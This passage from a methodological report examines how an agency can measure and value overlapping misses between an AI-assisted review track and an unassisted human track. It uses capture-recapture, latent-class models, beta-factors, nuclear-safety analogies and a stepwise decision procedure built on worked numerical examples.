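The greatest risk is that planted errors are unlike real ones. Litvak chose errors evenly across types, but some types are surely more common than others in published papers, and nobody knows the true proportions. The mix of error types strongly affects overlap.

| Planted errors | Shared misses per 1,000 | Overlap ratio |
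|---|---|---|
| All ordinary | 1 | 1.0 |
| Half ordinary, half hard | 34 | 1.6 |
| Same mix as real defects (80% ordinary, 20% hard) | 14 | 2.3 |

With only ordinary errors, the agency would conclude that its tracks were independent. With half of each, it would overestimate the number of shared misses and underestimate the overlap ratio. If it knows the real mix, it can correct for this by reweighting the classes. Litvak considers estimating the mix from the detection rates, by assuming that a type which systems catch 10% of the time occurs ten times as often as it is detected. Litvak recognises that this fails for types that no system catches.

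Reweighting also cannot correct for planted errors that are easier or harder to catch than real ones in the same class. The best planted errors are probably copies of real frauds that reviewers missed at first, placed in new filings with different names and amounts. The agency should keep them secret and replace them from time to time, because reviewers talk and a provider may train its next model on the files it receives. The agency also has to remove planted filings before anyone acts on them.

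### How an audit can mislead

Even a few mistakes in the reference standard can inflate the count of shared errors. If the reference is wrong and both tracks are right, the audit records both as wrong. Suppose two tracks have the error rates in the example of Amoei and colleagues, err independently, and share seven errors in 1,000 cases. If the reference is wrong on ten random cases, the audit will show about 15 shared errors and an overlap ratio of 1.8. Before drawing conclusions, the agency should therefore re-examine every case recorded as "both wrong", and a sample of the "both right" cases for comparison.

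A reference standard prepared with AI is likely to err in the opposite direction, because it can hide the errors that the second track exists to catch. If the AI used to prepare it misses the same forged receipt as the AI-assisted track, the audit counts the filing as sound. An unassisted reviewer who spotted the forgery is then scored as raising a false alarm, and if that reviewer missed it too, both tracks are scored as correct.

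Using AI only to match reviewers' comments to known errors is less risky, but the matches still need checking. Litvak checked only some of the matches by hand. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, three models from different companies voted on each match and were unanimous 93.5% of the time in the first round. Their agreement is only partly reassuring, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and a person checked the matches for just one paper.

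Pooling different kinds of cases can also mislead. Two of the most successful systems in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* had a phi of 0.27 across all planted errors in the astrophysics papers, but only about 0.04 on citation errors and on numerical errors separately. Both systems found citation errors much harder to detect than numerical ones, and the published detection rates imply that such differences between error types account for nearly half of the 0.27. An agency could mistake that part for contamination. Pooling can also hide heavy overlap between the tracks' errors on a small class of filings that could do serious harm, if the errors overlap very little on everything else.

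Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably try harder. Suppose the unassisted reviewers at the invented agency take extra care during the audit and miss 1% of ordinary filings instead of 5%, and 25% of hard ones instead of 30%. The audit would find 58 misses instead of 100 and 11 shared misses instead of 14, so the pair would look safer than it is. But the overlap ratio would rise from 2.3 to 3.2, because extra care mostly prevents misses on ordinary filings. To avoid both distortions, the agency can mix unmarked audit cases into the normal workload and keep the usual deadlines.

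Finally, the AI may have changed since the audit. Several of the model names Litvak used stay the same when the provider replaces the underlying model, and the two commercial reviewing tools gave no version number. Litvak could identify those versions only by the date of each run. An agency's contracts should allow it to test a fixed version and require the provider to announce changes.

### When to repeat the audit

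Amoei and colleagues recommend a new audit after any material change to the model or any safety signal, and want named people to have the authority to pause the tool in the meantime. An agency also has reason to repeat the audit when reviewers get new guidance, a new type of filing appears, or the people working on the unassisted track change.

The two tracks can share more misses even after an update makes the AI more accurate. Suppose an update reduces the AI-assisted track's misses on ordinary filings from 16 to 2 but increases its misses on hard ones from 44 to 52. Its total falls from 60 to 54, but the two tracks now share about 16 misses instead of 14. Amoei and colleagues call this complementarity drift: the AI gets better on average, but more of its errors fall on cases that people also get wrong. The same can happen without an update if reviewers gradually learn to defer to the AI.

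Between full audits, they recommend recalculating the four counts from samples of current work and watching for a rise in shared errors or a fall in the share of human errors that the model catches. An agency should also monitor how many of the AI-assisted track's misses its unassisted reviewers catch. Small samples will give many false signals. If the invented agency examines 250 defective filings each quarter, it should expect three or four shared misses. Even if nothing had changed, it would find seven or more in about 1 of every 15 quarters. It should therefore combine results from several quarters before reacting, unless the missed cases are serious.

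A bank of audited cases makes the measurement easier to repeat. The unassisted reviewers' verdicts do not depend on the AI, so when the AI changes, the agency only needs to put the same cases through the AI-assisted track again, with staff who have not seen them. Reusing the cases also makes changes in the results easier to detect than a fresh sample would. The stored verdicts become outdated if the unassisted track changes. If shared misses rise although the AI has stayed the same, the agency can check for inherited error by comparing exposed and never-exposed reviewers.

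## Measuring shared errors when the right answers are unknown

Few agencies have a trusted answer for more than a small share of their cases. For the rest, they have only the two tracks' verdicts. The usual ways of estimating errors from verdicts alone share a flaw. As the tracks' misses become more alike, the estimate of how many cases both tracks miss goes down.

### Investigating only the disagreements

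When two tracks disagree about a filing, one of them must be wrong, so checking disagreements is an efficient way to find errors. Many bodies investigate only the disagreements and accept every verdict on which the tracks agree. But the tracks also agree when both miss the same problem, so these bodies never investigate shared misses.

Medical researchers call this practice discrepant resolution. A laboratory compares a new test with an established one, retests only the specimens on which they differ, and treats the result as correct. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* has an appendix on the problems this causes, but the practice continues. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* compared two tests for respiratory viruses. For four of the viruses, it used a third test on the specimens on which the first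 two disagreed and took the majority result as the reference. If both original tests had missed a virus, nobody would have retested that specimen.

The practice also makes each track look better than it is. Suppose the invented agency's tracks share 14 misses and investigators settle every disagreement correctly. The investigators will know of 986 defective filings and will count 46 misses by the AI-assisted track, a miss rate of 4.7% instead of the true 6%. If the unassisted reviewers then train on AI output and shared misses rise to 36, the tracks will disagree on 72 defective filings instead of 132. The AI-assisted track's apparent miss rate will fall to 2.5%, although it still misses 60 filings. The agency's check will be much weaker because 36 defective filings will get past both tracks instead of 14.

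Highly accurate reviewers can share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better of two responses. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. In up to 28% of comparisons between sets of responses, one set looked significantly better when the votes of ten weaker judges were counted as separate evidence, but not when each item was counted once.

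### Estimating the hidden defects from two searches

Capture–recapture is a method that ecologists developed for counting wild animals. They catch and mark *n*₁ fish, release them, later catch *n*₂ fish, and find that *m* of these carry a mark. If marked fish are as likely as others to turn up in the second catch, the marked share of that catch estimates the marked share of the whole lake, so the lake holds about

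*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m* fish.

An agency can use capture-recapture to estimate the total number of defective filings, treating those found by each track as a separate sample. It first has to confirm the flags, because a false alarm from one track would look like a defect that the other had missed. Subtracting the number of defective filings that at least one track found from the estimated total gives an estimate of how many both missed.

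| Per 1,000 defective filings | Independent errors | Shared difficulty | After training on AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted track finds (*n*₁) | 940 | 940 | 940 |
| Unassisted track finds (*n*₂) | 900 | 900 | 916 |
| Both find (*m*) | 846 | 854 | 892 |
| At least one finds | 994 | 986 | 964 |
| Estimated total (*n*₁*n*₂/*m*) | 1,000 | 991 | 965 |
| Estimated shared misses | 6 | 5 | 1 |
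| Actual shared misses | 6 | 14 | 36 |

The method is accurate when the two tracks' errors are independent and becomes less accurate as the errors become more dependent. Under this method, a large overlap between the defects the two tracks catch implies that few defects remain, but the overlap may be large because both tracks find the same easy defects. In the worst case, the unassisted track misses all 60 filings that the AI-assisted track misses, and the formula estimates zero shared misses instead of 60.

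Statisticians who apply the method to official records know this problem well. *On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) distinguishes dependence caused by communication between two lists from dependence caused by the nature of the events. These correspond roughly to contamination and shared difficulty. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* gives a Norwegian example of communication. When the police and the labour inspectorate learn of a death at work, the physician who examines the body probably hears about it too and records it as work-related. Deaths that reach one register therefore tend to reach the others, and the estimate of unregistered deaths is too low.

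An agency can correct for shared difficulty by applying the formula to each class of filing separately. In the running example, this gives 0.8 shared misses among ordinary filings and 13.2 among hard ones, for the correct total of 14. This works only because the tracks' misses are independent within each class. Once training on AI output makes those misses dependent, the same procedure gives about 2 shared misses when there are actually 36.

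Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, suggest giving a range instead of a single figure. They used this approach to estimate how many people inject drugs in Brussels. One of their methods limits how strongly the lists may interact, which for two lists means limiting the odds ratio. The number of shared misses is then

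odds ratio × (defects only the first track finds × defects only the second finds) / defects both find.

Ordinary capture–recapture assumes an odds ratio of 1. If earlier audits with known answers suggest that it lies between 1 and 5, the invented agency would estimate 5 to 23 shared misses, which includes the true number, 14. But after the reviewers train on AI output, the true odds ratio is about 28, and the same limits would give a range of 1 to 6 although the true number is 36. The agency can therefore rely on the range only if it knows that the limits hold for its current reviewers.

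### Why two tracks are too few for a latent-class model

A latent-class model is meant to estimate more than capture–recapture does. It treats each filing's true status as hidden, or latent, and is fitted by finding the defect rate, miss rates and false-alarm rates that best reproduce the observed verdicts. Epidemiologists use such models when no test for a disease is reliable enough to serve as a reference standard.

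Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, explain the main limit, which is that a model generally needs at least one count that is free to vary for every unknown. Two tracks can produce four combinations of verdicts, but only three of the four counts are free to vary because the total number of filings is fixed. There are five unknowns: the defect rate, and each track's miss rate and false-alarm rate. Allowing for dependence between the tracks adds two more, one for defective filings and one for sound ones.

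| Design | Free counts | Unknowns if errors are independent | Unknowns if the two tracks' errors may be dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tracks, one caseload | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Two tracks, two caseloads with different defect rates | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Two tracks and a third source, one caseload | 7 | 7 | 9 |

A second caseload, such as filings from another region, helps only if each track has the same error rates in both caseloads, and it works badly if the two caseloads have similar defect rates. The method still requires assuming that the tracks' errors are independent, which is what the agency wants to test.

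Adding more AI judges does not by itself solve the problem. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that without any assumption about how the judges' errors depend on each other, the defect rate is "completely unidentified". Any set of verdicts could have come from judges whose flags were unrelated to whether a filing was defective, so every defect rate from 0 to 100% fits the data. Assuming that defective filings receive at least as many flags as sound ones does not narrow the range.

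Outside evidence about accuracy narrows the range. Suppose the invented agency has confirmed 986 defects, and an audit with known answers shows that the two tracks together miss at most 2.3% of defects. The total is then at most 986 / 0.977 = 1,009, so at most 23 defects remain hidden. This limit holds regardless of any dependence between the tracks, provided the audit used the same mix of defects as the caseload. Chen and colleagues also advise recording which judge gave which answer. When applied to toxic comments, this gave a range about half as wide as recording only the number of flags did.

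The verdicts also don't reliably show whether it is safe to assume that errors are independent. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated about half a million studies with four tests, two of which had dependent errors. Standard checks identified the dependent pair only 10–12% of the time, and wrongly flagged the other two tests in 50–65% of studies. Models that assumed independence typically overestimated the dependent tests' ability to detect disease, by a median of 9 percentage points, and underestimated how common the disease was. An agency that wrongly assumed independence would likewise underestimate how many defects it had and overestimate how well its reviewers detected them.

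More flexible models help if the analyst already knows which tests depend on each other. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) found large improvements in that situation, but often could not get stable estimates when the dependence was complex and unknown.

### How assuming independence can reverse a verdict

A wrong assumption about dependence can also change the decision on a single case. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes three hypothetical AI judges answering a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely beforehand. Judges 1 and 3 tend to vote alike, while judge 2 tends to differ from them. On one item, judge 1 votes no and the other two vote yes.

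If we treat the votes as independent and use each judge's true error rates, we get a 96.8% probability that the answer is yes, but the actual probability is 3.8%. This combination of votes is rare either way, but it is 25 times as likely when the answer is no (0.48%) as when it is yes (0.02%). We can't tell which combinations are rare from the judges' separate error rates.

The example is extreme, since judges 1 and 3 are wrong more often than they are right. But Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested six real models as judges on three tasks. A statistical model that allowed for dependence between pairs of judges was more accurate than a weighted vote that assumed independence. Accuracy rose from 82% to 90% in judging whether a passage answered a question, from 72% to 79% in identifying toxic comments and from 61% to 68% in checking summaries. They were able to fit the statistical model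 without the right answers because six judges produce 63 free counts, whereas two review tracks produce three.

When the reviewers are AI models, a few known answers may be enough to estimate their shared errors fairly well. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) fitted a model to labelled cases and used it to estimate how strongly AI classifiers' errors were correlated on other cases, without using those cases' labels. On six of seven tasks, the estimates were within 4% of the measured correlations on average. However, the new cases came from the same collections as the labelled ones, so the estimates may be less accurate when an agency faces a new type of fraud. Nobody seems to have tried the method on a pair of tracks that includes people.

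### What a third source adds

A third source can reveal dependence between two others. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* compared three lists of breast cancer cases, from a pathology register, team meetings and screening. Capture–recapture with the meeting and screening lists gave an estimate of 958 cases, but pairing each of them with the pathology register gave 814 and 766. The mismatch led the researchers to test for dependence, and they found that patients on the meeting list were less likely than expected to be on the screening list. Merging those two lists and comparing the result with the pathology register gave 803. Without the pathology register, the researchers would have had no reason to doubt the estimate of 958.

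The third source has to work on a different basis from the other two. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients* assumed its three typhoid tests were independent because they had different targets. But two of them detect antibodies, so a patient who produces few antibodies could well test negative on both. A third reader of the same case file would have a similar weakness. Payment records from a bank or an inspector's visit to the premises would be a better third source, because a forged invoice that deceives every reader would not change the bank's records or what is in the warehouse.

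A source that never flags a sound filing as defective is especially useful, even if it finds only some of the defects. Suppose bank records reveal 400 of the invented agency's 1,000 defective filings. The agency can look up how both tracks judged those 400. If both passed 6 of them, it would estimate the rate of shared misses at 1.5%, close to the true 1.4%. The estimate is reliable only if the bank records reveal shared misses as readily as other defects. If they mostly show crude frauds that reviewers also catch, the estimate will be too low.

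### Re-examining filings that both tracks passed

The most reliable method is to draw a random sample of the filings that both tracks passed and investigate each sampled filing thoroughly. Dependence between the tracks cannot affect which filings a random draw selects.

Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, call such a sample an anchor stream. They used one to count breast cancer recurrences in Atlanta. Hospital reports had already identified some recurrences, and staff then examined the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients to find out how many the reports had missed. In its simplest form, the estimated total is

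cases already found + new cases in the sample / sampling probability.

If the agency samples one passed filing in five, for example, each new defect it finds represents five. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) sets conditions for this design that also apply to an agency. The agency should draw the sample after both tracks have finished, so that reviewers don't know which filings it will include. Almost nobody selected should be able to refuse. The investigation should also identify defects without error, so it may need a site visit or a call to the supposed customer.

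The drawback is the large sample needed to find shared misses. Suppose the invented agency receives 110,000 filings, of which 1,000 are defective. Both tracks pass about 99,000, including the 14 shared misses. The probability that a random sample of *n* of these filings contains none of the 14 is about (1 − *n*/99,000)¹⁴.

| Passed filings investigated | Chance of finding none of 14 shared misses | Chance of finding none of 36 |
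|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87% | 69% |
| 5,000 | 48% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 23% | 2% |
| 19,000 | 5% | under 0.1% |

The agency would therefore need about 19,000 investigations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 14, or about 24,000 if investigators recognise only 80% of the defects they examine. Measuring the rate precisely would take more investigations. If the agency found three defects in a sample of 19,000, it would estimate a total of 16, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 42.

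A clean sample of 1,000 is weak evidence of safety. If there were 295 shared misses, nearly a quarter of all the defects, a sample of that size would still come up clean 5% of the time. It can rule out a very large overlap, but it cannot distinguish 14 shared misses from 6 or 36.

The agency can find shared misses with fewer investigations if it samples more heavily where they are likely. Suppose that hard filings make up a tenth of the filings that both tracks passed but contain 13 of the 14 shared misses. The agency would then need to investigate about 2,000 hard filings for a 95% chance of finding a shared miss. It should still sample some ordinary filings, in case its idea of what is hard is wrong, and weight each shared miss it finds to account for the sampling rate of its class. Mixing in a few flagged filings will keep investigators from assuming that both tracks passed everything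 they receive.

### Waiting for errors to emerge

Some shared misses are discovered without sampling, such as when a company restates accounts that both tracks had accepted, or a machine that both had approved injures someone. The agency can then look up the verdicts, the version of the AI and the documents each track used, if it has kept these records for long enough.

Appeals are useful mainly for finding false alarms. An applicant who was wrongly refused has a reason to appeal, but one whose fraudulent application passed does not. An agency that judged its tracks by successful appeals could therefore have an excellent record while missing a lot of fraud. In a civil court, either party may lose, so appeals can reveal errors in both directions, though many losing parties cannot afford to appeal. An appeal is also a weak test if the appeal judges rely on the same file or AI summary as the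 original decision.

Accidents and restatements reveal misses, but slowly and selectively. If each of the invented agency's 14 shared misses had a 20% chance of surfacing within three years, the agency would expect to learn of about three in that time, and it might have replaced the AI by then. A large fraud that bankrupts a company is also more likely to surface than a small one that goes on for years. The agency should separately analyse any cases that surfaced because one track's flag led to an investigation, since neither track flags a shared miss.

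For these reasons, delayed outcomes are better for learning what kinds of defect both tracks miss than for estimating how many they miss. When a missed defect comes to light, the agency can search its other passed filings for the same features. If a fraud used invoices from a supplier that did not exist, checking every supplier in the passed filings against a company register may find more shared misses than thousands of random investigations. The agency should leave these finds out of its estimate of the overall rate of shared misses, because they come from a targeted search, not a random sample.

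## Deciding how much a partly dependent second track is worth

If an agency acts whenever either track flags a filing, the value of its second track depends on one number, the share of the first track's misses that the second also misses. With miss rates *a* and *b*, a shared-miss rate *s* and an overlap ratio *R*, that share is

*q* = *s* / *a* = *R* × *b*,

and the second track cuts the agency's misses by a factor of 1/*q*.

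| Unassisted track at the invented agency | Its miss rate | Overlap ratio | *q* | Misses left of 60 | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10% | 1 | 10% | 6 | 10 |
| Shared difficulty | 10% | 2.3 | 23% | 14 | 4.3 |
| After training on AI output | 8.4% | 7.1 | 59% | 36 | 1.7 |

Because *q* is the miss rate multiplied by the overlap ratio, a track that misses 5% of defective filings with an overlap ratio of 4 (a *q* of 20%) is a slightly better check than one that misses 10% with a ratio of 2.3 (a *q* of 23%).

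### The beta-factor

Safety engineers have long had to judge how much partly independent backups are worth. They call the problem common-cause failure. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) defines this as two or more components failing at the same time through a shared cause and a coupling mechanism. In review, the shared cause might be a forged bank letter, and the coupling mechanism might be the case file that both tracks read.

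The usual way to give partial credit is the beta-factor, β, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a common cause. If two similar components each fail with probability *p*, both fail with a probability of about

β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]².

The first term covers failures with a common cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. Adding the second component therefore cannot reduce failures by more than a factor of 1/β, however reliable the components are. With a β of 5% the limit is 20, and with 12% it is about 8.

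Engineers often set β with a checklist. The one in the international safety standard IEC 61508 has 37 questions about eight kinds of defence, and the answers add up to a score that determines β (Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*). Field data suggest that such judgements can be too optimistic. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and proposed β values of 11–20% for valves, detectors and other safety equipment, compared with 5–7% in a 2013 industry handbook. For certain types of equipment, some sites had no common-cause failures and others had very many.

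To borrow the method, an agency would need counts of shared misses from similar pairs of tracks, because a checklist score can't be interpreted until someone has compared it with real failures. The two tracks would also have to be alike, or the agency would need a separate β for each. For example, of the invented agency's 14 shared misses, about 9 would count as common-cause and 5 as coincidence. Those 9 are 16% of the AI-assisted track's misses but 9% of the unassisted track's.

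Finally, β would have to stay the same as the tracks improve, and it probably wouldn't. If the AI-assisted track stopped missing ordinary filings, its misses would fall from 60 to 44, and a fixed β would predict about 10 shared misses. There would still be 13, because nearly all the shared misses are hard filings. A checklist may still be useful as a list of things to fix, but *q* has to come from an audit.

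### Manual backup for nuclear reactors

A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when conditions become dangerous. If several copies of the system run the same software, one design error can disable them all. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore expects applicants who want to install a digital system to show what would happen if all the copies failed this way. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the NRC's guidance for the staff who assess these applications, allows applicants to show that the failure is prevented, that its consequences are tolerable, or that a different system, which may be a person at a control panel, would cope with it.

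The NRC credits manual action only under certain conditions:

- A human-factors evaluation has shown that operators can do it reliably and in time.
- The displays and controls they use are unlikely to fail from the same cause as the digital system. For example, manual controls should connect downstream of any equipment that the failure could affect.
- The equipment is accessible and works in the conditions that the event would create.

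If the applicant instead relies on diversity within the digital system, the diverse parts must not share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect both.

The guidance mentions a method for scoring how diverse a system is, but warns that nobody has benchmarked it and that it should not be the sole basis for a decision. An applicant may calculate the risk by assuming that the common-cause failure is certain to happen. The failure then counts as not risk-significant if it adds less than one in a million per year to the frequency of core damage and less than one in ten million per year to the frequency of a large early release of radioactivity. An applicant who assumes a lower probability has to justify it.

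An oversight body can do this worst-case calculation without data on overlap by assuming that its second track misses everything the first misses. It needs an agreed limit on harm to compare the result with, and few regulators or courts have a numerical one. It can also give the second track credit for one named failure at a time. Suppose the body fears that its AI will skip badly scanned annexes. It can credit the unassisted track with protection against that failure if the reviewers receive the paper originals, have time to read them, and have found missing annexes in a test.

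The comparison with reactors has limits. An operator who sees the temperature rising knows that something is wrong, but a well-forged invoice gives a reviewer no such signal. In this respect, a manual backup in a control room is more like a fallback than a check. The NRC's diversity tests also apply to equipment, so they would not reveal that a reviewer had learned the AI's mistakes in training.

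The nuclear rules may change. An executive order of May 2025 requires a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations and guidance (Federal Register, 2026). In November 2026 the NRC proposed to remove wording in related guidance that plant operators had read as barring digital replacements of reactor protection systems (Headwaters Wire, *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance*, 2026). Liu and Ma (2026) acknowledge in *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* that common-cause failure in digital systems remains hard to assess even in this industry.

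### Ways to spend the same money

A second track also has to be better than whatever else the money could buy. Suppose that a tenth of the invented agency's 110,000 filings belong to the hard class. In a full unassisted track, reviewers read every filing. The agency could instead pay for a tenth as many readings, or send reviewers to visit premises. As before, visiting reviewers miss 2% of hard defective filings. Suppose also that a visit costs as much as ten readings.

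| Use of the money | Misses left of 60, budget of a full track | Misses left of 60, a tenth of that budget |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted reading, filings chosen at random | 14 | 55 |
| Unassisted reading, hard filings first | 14 | 29 |
| The same, after training on AI output | 36 | 51 |
| Visits, hard filings first | 17 | 56 |

With the small budget, reading the hard filings catches 31 of the first track's misses, while reading a random tenth catches fewer than 5. The random sample is still worth a small part of the budget because it lets the agency check whether it is right about which filings are hard.

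Reading only hard filings also causes far fewer false alarms. If the unassisted track wrongly flags 5% of sound filings, having it read every filing produces about 5,200 false alarms on filings the AI-assisted track had passed, or more than 100 for each extra defect caught. Reading only the hard tenth produces about 17 per extra defect. Where a false alarm delays someone's benefits, avoiding false alarms may matter more than saving on reviewers' salaries.

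The agency could instead improve its first track. To match the benefit of adding a full second track, the AI-assisted track would have to cut its miss rate from 6% to 1.4%. It would only have to reach 3.6% to match adding a second track whose reviewers trained on AI output. The more the two tracks' errors overlap, the less the first track has to improve to replace the second, though a better first track would not give the agency a fallback.

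Whether forced diversity is worthwhile depends on how much a visit costs. If a visit costs ten times as much as a reading, visits do slightly worse than a full track of readers. If it costs five times as much, the agency could visit every hard filing and still afford to read more than half of the ordinary ones, which would leave about 8 misses.

An outside reference, such as bank records, doesn't depend on a reviewer's judgement. If the records reveal 40% of defective filings, including 40% of those the first track misses, checking the records for every filing would leave 36 misses without a second track, or 8 with a full one. If they mostly reveal crude frauds, the gain would be smaller.

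### Diversity without a source of truth

Writing about AI tools that review AI-written software, Zietsman (2026) argues that using different reviewers makes their errors less correlated but gives none of them a way to know the right answer. If nobody has written down what a program should do, a reviewer from another company still has only the program to go by.

In one of Zietsman's experiments, four AI reviewers checked five short programs, each with a planted error that broke a published rule in a specialist field. Each reviewer examined each program five times without seeing the rule. One program swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Google's model caught this every time and the other three never did, so adding Google's model to any of the others would have helped. Another program broke a medical coding rule about which codes may serve as a principal diagnosis,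 and the reviewers missed it in all 20 attempts. Tests written from the rules caught all five errors.

The experiment is small, and the tests had an unfair advantage because whoever wrote them knew where the errors were. An accident in an earlier experiment supports the argument more naturally. The programs' descriptions mistakenly stated the rules, so the AI reviewer could compare the code with them. Zietsman had to remove the rules from the descriptions and rerun the test.

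This gives an agency a reason to get the missing information before seeking another opinion. If both tracks misunderstand a rule on depreciation, a third reader may too, but the text of the rule would settle the question. People can also supply such information when they know an unpublished internal policy that no model could have learned. An outside reference can also be wrong. Bishop makes this point about software specifications, warning that heavy investment in diverse programs may only produce programs that conform closely to the wrong requirement.

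### What the food-benefit simulation assumes

Chohlas-Wood's simulation of US food-benefit payments supports combining AI flags with ordinary human review. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more must pay part of the cost of benefits. Of the 27 jurisdictions at or above that rate, combined review brought 26 below it in the simulation, human review guided by risk scores brought 25, and AI flags alone brought 19.

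However, an ordinary check in the simulation finds an error half the time, even when the AI missed it. An agency would need to test whether human and AI checks are independent in this way. Since AI misses 20% of visible errors, an ordinary search of the unflagged cases would leave about 10% undetected. If people found only 20% of the errors that AI misses, 16% would remain undetected. Chohlas-Wood varied nine sets of assumptions, including review times and success rates, but none of these tests made human success depend on whether the AI had succeeded. The sevenfold cost advantage of combined review over review by risk score alone may therefore be overstated.

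In the main design, reviewers also stop searching a case once they have checked its flags. In an alternative design, they also search the unflagged parts of flagged cases, and all 27 jurisdictions get below 6%, though usually at a higher cost. An agency should be wary of letting one flag end the search for other defects.

### When the tracks disagree

If the agency always follows the AI-assisted track when the two disagree, the unassisted track never changes the final verdict, so the agency misses the same 60 defective filings it would miss without a second track. If it always follows the unassisted track, it misses 100. If the people who settle disagreements merely tend to favour one track, the agency loses part of the benefit of having two. For example, if they accept only half of the unassisted track's correct flags, the agency loses 23 of that track's 46 extra catches.

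The agency also should not rely on another reader to settle disagreements from the same file. Suppose this third reader misses 5% of ordinary and 30% of hard defective filings, as the unassisted reviewers do. The reader would wrongly clear about 26 of the 132 disputed defective filings, raising the agency's misses from 14 to 40. The real figure would probably be lower, since the third reader can see why someone flagged the filing. But hard filings are overrepresented among disagreements, and rereading the same documents does not make them easier to judge.

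Software testing offers a better model. Bishop describes an experiment in which engineers analysed all three programs whenever their outputs differed, and found 31 of 33 faults. In two other experiments, a fault counted as found only if a majority vote identified it, and the totals were 18 of 27 and 123 of 270. Bishop thinks this difference in procedure may explain part of the gap.

The agency should therefore let either track open an inquiry on its own, and have someone outside both tracks settle it with evidence that neither had, such as a call to the supposed supplier. This person should see the reasons for the flag but not which track raised it. In some Canadian-designed reactors, each of two different computer systems triggers its own shutdown mechanism and neither can overrule the other, so no one has to settle a disagreement between them. That works because shutting down a reactor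 is nearly always safe. Refusing a benefit or convicting a defendant can do harm, so a regulator or court should respond to a single flag with an inquiry rather than a penalty.

### Whether a dependent track is worth keeping

Even after its reviewers have trained on AI output, the unassisted track catches 24 of the 60 defective filings that the first track misses, and it remains available as a fallback. In the software experiments, voting among programs produced large average gains even though the programs' failures were far from independent. An agency therefore should not abolish a second track just because an audit has found overlap.

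The main argument against keeping the second track is that it can give false assurance. An agency that multiplied the two miss rates after the training would believe that 5 defective filings in 1,000 were getting through, when the true number was 36. If the agency then cut its field inspections, the public could be worse off than with one track and an accurate estimate of that track's errors.

Reviewers may also work less carefully if they expect someone else to catch their mistakes, so adding a highly dependent second track can easily do more harm than good. With a *q* of 23%, the AI-assisted track's miss rate would have to rise from 6% to 26% before the pair missed as much as that track alone did at full effort. With a *q* of 59%, a rise to 10% would be enough. Both figures assume that the second track catches the additional misses at the same rate as the others.

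The agency can measure this effect by telling the AI-assisted reviewers that a random part of their caseload will have no second review, then comparing the share of planted errors they miss in that part and in the rest. If they miss more where they expect a second review, the agency can stop telling them which filings will get one.

### A decision procedure

An agency should set its limits before it sees any results, because managers who have already paid for a second track will be tempted to adjust the limits.

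1. Decide how many misses are tolerable. Suppose the invented agency accepts 25 per 1,000 defective filings.

2. Calculate the worst case, in which the second track catches nothing that the first missed. If 60 misses were tolerable, the agency would need a second track only as a fallback.

3. Compare the second track with other uses of the money, starting with outside references and hard filings.

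4. Measure *q* in an audit and use the upper end of its 95% interval. If the second track also misses 14 of the first track's 60 misses, the interval runs from about 14% to 35%. The agency may then claim that the second track reduces misses by a factor of 2.8, not 4.3, and should plan for 21 misses per 1,000.

5. Apply limits such as these, which follow from the tolerance of 25 misses and would differ for another agency.

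| Upper end of the interval for *q* | Decision |
|---|---|
| Up to 40% | Count the track as a check, using the cautious factor |
| 40% to 75% | Keep the track, claim no credit for it, and look for the causes of the overlap |
| Above 75% | Spend the money elsewhere, unless the agency needs a fallback |

6. Name the person who settles disagreements and the evidence that person can demand.

7. Withdraw the credit after any change that calls for a new audit, and restore it only once the audit is done. In the running example, training the unassisted reviewers on AI output would raise the upper end of the interval from 35% to about 71%, and the agency would have to plan for 60 misses again until it had reduced the overlap.
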